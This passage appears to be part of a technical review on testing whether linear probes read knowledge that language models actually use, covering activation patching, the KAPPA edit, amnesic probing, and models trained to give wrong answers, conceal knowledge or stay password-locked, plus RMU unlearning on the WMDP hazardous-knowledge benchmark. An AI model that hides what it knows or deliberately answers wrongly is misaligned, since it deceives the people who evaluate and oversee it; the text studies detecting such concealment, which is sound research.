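A probe could pass every check for cues and still read a signal that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. They can also try the probe on models whose knowledge they can establish independently, such as models they have trained to hide or lose knowledge.

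### Patching a single direction

Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Wong and colleagues copy it from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, where a different letter is correct. If the copied part controls the answer, the model should shift towards the clean prompt's letter.

Suppose the clean prompt is the lettered seeds question, with "B. pumpkin" and "C. soda can". The corrupted prompt swaps the two options' texts, so the correct letter changes from B to C. Copying a whole hidden state would also copy the option's wording and position. The researcher therefore copies a single number, the probe's score, to test only what the probe measures.

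Let w be the probe's weights, rescaled to length 1, and let r be the corrupted state. The scores in the two runs are s_clean = w · r_clean and s_corrupt = w · r. The patched state r′ should have the clean score and otherwise stay as close to r as possible. Any change to r is some amount a along w plus a part u perpendicular to w:

r′ = r + a w + u

Since w has length 1, the new score is s_corrupt + a, which equals s_clean only if a = s_clean − s_corrupt. The part u has no effect on the score and only makes the change larger, so the smallest change leaves it out:

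r′ = r + (s_clean − s_corrupt) w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (2, 1), and let the clean score be 4. The corrupted score is 2, so the patch adds (4 − 2)w = (1.2, 1.6). The new state is (3.2, 2.6), and its score is 4.

To measure the effect on the answer, Wong and colleagues use a ratio called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the clean prompt's letter, which is B in the example. If B scores 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 10 after patching, faithfulness is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4), or 0.75. Faithfulness is 0 if the patch leaves the corrupted run's score unchanged and 1 if it fully restores the clean run's score.

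Faithfulness tracks the score of only one letter. If C still scores 12 after the patch, the model still answers C, so a faithfulness of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the answers changed.

### Patching the options

Wong and colleagues patched the line breaks after the correct option and the option swapped with it. In some corrupted prompts, they swapped the two options' texts, as above. In others, they swapped the letters and left the texts in order, giving "C. pumpkin" followed by "B. soda can".

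They also tried two ways of matching the options. Matching by content copies the score after "pumpkin" in the clean prompt to the line break after "pumpkin" in the corrupted one. Matching by letter copies the score after option B in the clean prompt to the line break after option B in the corrupted one, where the option's text is now "soda can". The table gives the faithfulness of the one-direction patch and, in brackets, the figure for copying the whole hidden state.

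| Model | Corrupted prompt | Matched by content | Matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letters swapped | −0.01 (1.02) | 0.87 (0.94) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Texts swapped | −0.28 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.18) |
| Qwen3 8B | Letters swapped | 0.05 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.72) |
| Qwen3 8B | Texts swapped | 0.00 (0.71) | 0.38 (0.91) |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is coupled to the letter, because it transfers well when matched by letter and hardly at all when matched by content. A simpler explanation is that pumpkin is the correct answer in both prompts, so a probe for correctness should give it a high score in both. The difference s_clean − s_corrupt is then close to zero, and the patch adds almost nothing. Matching by content would therefore fail even if the signal had nothing to do with letters.

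The results for matching by letter are more informative. That patch raises soda can's correctness score and lowers pumpkin's, and the model shifts towards soda can's letter. This is good evidence that Llama uses the signal the probe reads, or something that varies closely with it. In Qwen, the patch restored less than half of the score. Wong and colleagues note that a single direction may be too narrow if the model spreads its evaluation of an option over several. Adding vectors of the same length in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the probe.

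In Llama, with the texts swapped and the options matched by letter, copying the entire state gave a faithfulness of only 0.18, compared with 0.75 for the single direction. This is odd because the whole-state patch makes exactly the same change along w, so the rest of the copied state must have counteracted that change. Wong and colleagues suggest that the rest of the state was inconsistent with the surrounding text. The tokens of "soda can" kept their own states, while the line break after them received a state the model had computed after "pumpkin".

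### Patching the winner

For the four-way probes, which predict the winning option from a single hidden state, Wong and colleagues copied the part of the state that lies in the span of the probe's four weight vectors. This had almost no effect at the end of the option list or at the word "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer. It exceeded 1 there, meaning that the patched run scored the clean letter even higher than the clean run did.

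The test's design partly explains why the patch failed at the end of the list. The permutation test showed that the probe there reads the winning option's position. When the corrupted prompt swaps only the letters, pumpkin is second in both prompts, so there is no difference in position to copy. However, the patch also failed when the prompts swapped the texts, which does change the position.

But this doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal. The line breaks after the individual options also hold correctness signals, and later tokens can attend to them directly. If the model can use either these signals or the one at the end of the list, changing only one source may have little effect. A stronger test would patch the end of the list and the individual line breaks together, and compare the result with patching the line breaks alone.

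The success at the bracket is less surprising because the model computes its letter scores from that token. Directions that predict the letter in late layers are therefore likely to affect it.

### Making the model follow the probe

KAPPA, the intervention with which Park and colleagues make a model's choice follow its knowledge probe, reads two lists of scores from the same hidden state h, one score per option in each:

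k = W_knowᵀ h + b_know

p = W_predᵀ h + b_pred

The list k comes from the knowledge probe and p from the prediction probe. Each matrix W has one column of weights per option. KAPPA then looks for the closest state h′ to which the prediction probe would give the scores k:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_predᵀ h′ + b_pred = k

The solution follows the same reasoning as the one-direction patch. Any change perpendicular to all the prediction weights would leave the scores as they are, so the smallest change is a combination of those weights, W_pred c. This raises the scores by W_predᵀ W_pred c, which has to equal k − p. Solving for c gives

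h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (k − p)

In a simplified case, each probe gives one score, which is positive for B and negative for D. Let the state be h = (1, 2), with knowledge weights (0, 1) and prediction weights (−2, 0). The knowledge score is 2, which favors B, and the prediction score is −2, which favors D. The difference between the scores is 4, which equals the squared length of the prediction weights, so KAPPA adds those weights to h once. The new state is (−1, 2), and both scores are 2.

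In their experiments, Park and colleagues pushed much harder than this. They multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when they edited one layer, and by 10 when they edited three or six consecutive layers. They applied the edit at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. For comparison, they tried ordinary steering, which adds a fixed mean-difference vector to the hidden states. These are the accuracies on TruthfulQA:

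| Model | Unedited | Steering | KAPPA, 1 layer | KAPPA, 3 layers | KAPPA, 6 layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 62.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 60.1% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 61.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

Llama's rise from 56.7% to 73.5% closed most of the gap to the probe, but in the three Qwen models the best version of KAPPA closed only 22% to 43% of the gap. After the six-layer edit, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with its knowledge probe on 67.3% of prompts, up from 61.8%. The prediction probe was accurate at every edited layer, yet large changes to its scores often left the model's answer unchanged. A probe can therefore predict a model's choice well from directions that only weakly control that choice.

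More layers did not always help. On the BBQ questions about religion, Llama's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 76.5% with three layers and to only 68.8% with six.

The effects on free-form answers were small. Park and colleagues removed the options and applied the one-layer edit to Qwen 2.5 7B while it generated answers. Accuracy went from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, from 89.7% to 89.9% on the BBQ age questions, and from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 42% would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the TruthfulQA gain could easily be luck. A real gain would be notable, because the probes were trained only to predict labels such as "2" or "B".

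Other evidence also suggests that KAPPA does more than raise the score of one label. At the edited layers, the average angle between the prediction probe's subspace and the output weights for the labels was 65° to 70°, closer than random subspaces would be but far from full overlap. Later layers seem to turn the edited content into a label.

### What a successful edit proves

KAPPA writes the knowledge probe's prediction into the part of the hidden state that drives the answer. Its success shows that this part affects the answer, but not that the model itself represented the probe's prediction.

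For example, if a researcher took k from the answer key instead of the probe, with a high score for the correct option and low scores for the others, the same formula would push the model towards the right answer on every question. Accuracy would probably rise more than it does with the probe, although the knowledge would come entirely from the answer key. Scores from an options-only probe, which never sees the question, would also raise accuracy on any benchmark where that probe beats the model.

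How much KAPPA helps therefore depends mainly on how accurate the probe is and how strongly the edit controls the output. Neither factor shows where the probe's accuracy comes from. This matters most on TruthfulQA, where many answers can be guessed from the wording of the options. Repeating the experiment with an options-only probe would show how much of Llama's 16.8-point gain requires more than those cues.

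To get better answers to multiple-choice questions, a researcher could also skip the edit and simply report the probe's choice instead of the model's output. For Llama, the probe's choice is right 76.3% of the time.

A more direct test of use would be to change the knowledge probe's scores and check whether the model's answer changes to match, as Wong and colleagues did for single options. KAPPA mostly leaves those scores unchanged, because the two probes' weights are nearly perpendicular in the late layers. If raising the knowledge score for leaf made a model switch from pumpkin to leaf, the model would be using that signal. If the answer stayed the same, the signal might be real information that the model doesn't use, or something the probe had learned from the answer key.

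### Removing the signal

Instead of changing a signal, a researcher can delete it and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as amnesic probing. In its simplest form, it gives every option the same probe score:

h′ = h − (w · h − m) w

Here w again has length 1, and m is the average score over all options. This is the one-direction patch with the average as its target. If the model relies on the signal, its accuracy should fall. If accuracy stays the same, the model probably doesn't need it at this token and layer.

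Deleting one direction rarely removes all the information a probe can use. In the earlier example where every hidden state has two equal numbers, deleting the first leaves the same information in the second. Researchers therefore train a new probe on the edited states, delete its direction as well, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance. Deleting the difference between the class means is quicker. It gives correct and wrong options the same average state, so logistic regression can't learn anything from the states about which options are correct.

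Elazar and colleagues applied the method to grammatical properties in BERT. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions. This is direct evidence against ranking the importance of layers or properties by probe accuracy.

A fall in accuracy after deleting the probe's directions is hard to interpret. Deleting many directions damages a hidden state whatever they encode, so the researcher has to delete the same number of random directions for comparison. The deleted directions may also encode length, topic or plausibility, if these correlate with correctness. The problem is worse at the last token, because a knowledge probe there can be close to a prediction probe, as on MMLU STEM. Deleting its directions would then remove the model's choice of letter, and accuracy would fall even if the model had no separate signal for the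 correct answer.

If deleting the correctness signal does not lower accuracy, the information may survive in a nonlinear form that later layers can read but the probe can't. It may also survive at other tokens, and attention can bring it back one layer later. For answer options, it would make sense to delete the signal at all four line breaks and at every layer from the one where it first appears, then report accuracy separately for questions the model originally answered correctly and incorrectly. If the model holds right answers that it doesn't use, deleting them should not change its wrong answers.

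### Facts traced to the training data

Interventions test whether a model uses what a probe finds. To test whether the probe can detect knowledge, researchers need models whose knowledge they can establish without it. *LUMOS* uses OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. The researchers counted how often names of people, places and academic concepts occur in the corpus, then had another language model write four-option questions from passages about them. Some names were frequent, and others occurred exactly once. For facts that the models could not have read, the researchers used questions about news events after 25 March 2025.

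The paper's main comparison, for rare facts in the 7-billion-parameter model, is between 84% and 54%, but these figures are not comparable. The 54% is the model's accuracy, while the 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to correct answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every option, right or wrong, would also reach 84%.

*LUMOS* also reports a measure that can be. A classifier based on Azaria and Mitchell's method scores each option appended to the question, and the highest score counts as its answer. The table gives the accuracies without solved examples:

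| OLMo 2 model | Frequent names: model | Frequent names: probe | Rare names: model | Rare names: probe | Later events: model | Later events: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 90.8% | 53.6% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% |
| 13B | 87.7% | 91.3% | 60.9% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 93.0% | 68.2% | 79.4% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

On rare names, the probe's lead shrinks from 22 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. *LUMOS* concludes that models encode rare facts they fail to express, and that larger models express more of them.

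The last two columns cast doubt on this. They cover questions from Wikipedia articles on current events, which the models had no chance to read about. The probe still led by 20, 22 and 15 points, as much as for the rare facts or nearly so, so something other than stored facts must be able to produce such a lead. Some of the questions may be answerable from older knowledge, as *LUMOS* acknowledges, and the options may contain cues. On a second set of news questions, RealTime QA, the lead was only 4 to 13 points, so its size depends heavily on how the questions were put together.

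For its main analysis, *LUMOS* excludes every news question that any of the three models answered correctly at least once in free-form attempts. The probe's accuracy on current events then falls to between 49% and 60%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Excluding these questions gives a set of unknown facts that is fairer in one way, but it also selects for questions with unexpected answers.

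The scoring method also widens the gap. *LUMOS* averages accuracy over eleven replies, ten of which it samples from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.5 on every question, and less to each of the others. It would get every question right by always choosing the most probable letter, but its average under this method would be about 55%.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

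A model trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts provides a cleaner test, because researchers can check that it also knows the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer truthfully if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a rule that produces plausible mistakes if it contained Bob. One such rule is that a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

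The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could have learned to track either one. Bob's prompts distinguish the two, because a probe that tracks the output would reproduce Bob's errors and a probe that tracks the truth would not.

The researchers measured success by

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, scored against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, the best one reached an AUROC of 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

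This is some of the best evidence that probes can read an answer a model does not give. In some of the tasks, though, the model may have to work out the correct answer to give the wrong one. Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true total with its first digit raised by one, and the obvious way to check that is to calculate the true total. The hemisphere rule can be applied without the correct answer, and a logistic-regression probe still recovered 90% of the gap on that task's hard questions, compared with 74% for addition.

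The result was weaker on SciQ, the task most like an ordinary multiple-choice test. Each prompt contained a supporting passage, a science question and one proposed answer, and Bob called an answer correct if it appeared in the passage. The logistic-regression probe recovered only 43% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues point out that the models hardly learned to behave differently for Bob on this dataset, which makes that percentage less reliable.

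Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which AUROC minus 0.5 reaches 95% of its maximum. A researcher who instead chose the layer with the best validation score could end up with a probe that repeats the model's errors, and couldn't detect this from the validation data because the truth and the model's output agree there.

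*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) extends the test to multiple-choice questions, using models trained to hide what they know. Its readout gave a recognition score of 0.85 on MMLU questions whose answers one model concealed, compared with 0.30 on items that model did not know. The score was 0.93 for a model that other researchers had locked with a password, and 0.63 in a more naturalistic case of concealment.

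In all these experiments, fine-tuning added the wrong answers to a model that already had the right ones. Ordinary mistakes may arise differently. A model that picks "leaf" because its training text rarely mentioned pumpkin seeds may not contain the right answer, "pumpkin", anywhere. A probe that works on errors introduced by fine-tuning may therefore still fail on ordinary ones.

### Models after unlearning

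The opposite test is to remove knowledge and check that the probe stops finding it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method called RMU. According to *ICCU* (2026), the benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. RMU adjusts a model's weights so that its hidden states at a chosen layer move towards a random vector for hazardous text but stay close to their original values for other text.

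After unlearning with RMU, the readout in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* fell from 0.85 to 0.39 in Gemma 2 9B, about the same as the 0.35 for unknown items. In Qwen 2.5 7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.85 to 0.36. The readout therefore distinguishes concealed knowledge from knowledge that unlearning has disrupted.

When the researchers unlearned only cybersecurity, recognition also dropped from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. They call the effect domain-specific because these two subjects stayed readable, but losses of 23 and 25 points suggest considerable damage to content outside the target.

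The low scores are also hard to interpret. RMU scrambles hidden states, so a readout that depends on them should fail whether or not the facts are still in the weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that multiple-choice probes are too weak to settle this. Li and colleagues had checked RMU with a linear probe on intermediate layers, scored by multiple-choice accuracy. Unlearning can defeat such a probe just by disturbing the ranking of a few candidate tokens at one position. The paper instead trains a new output layer on the hidden states at each depth and uses it to generate whole answers. It finds that unlearning mostly leaves the sensitive content in the hidden states and makes the model's own output layer insensitive to it.

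A newly trained output layer is far more powerful than a linear probe. For a model like Zephyr 7B, it has more than 100 million weights, and it is trained on text about the topic the model was supposed to forget. Testing on held-out text rules out simple memorisation, but the layer could still learn facts that recur across texts on the topic. Training the same layer on a model that never saw the material would show how much the layer itself contributes.

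The label "removed" is uncertain as well. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct answers in WMDP share any long keyword with the texts that models are supposed to forget. In cybersecurity only 46.1% did. In biology 92.9% did, but many of those matches were coincidental. A model may therefore answer many of the questions using what it learned from other texts, and a probe that still finds those answers after unlearning is not necessarily wrong.

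*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses sequences generated from an artificial grammar, so the researchers know exactly which rules fine-tuning deleted. They fit a linear probe on sequences that use only the kept rules, then test it on sequences where the relevant part follows a deleted rule. The probe can therefore succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. The model's behaviour changed quickly but its representations drifted slowly, so a probe's result can depend on how long after the start of unlearning the researcher runs it.
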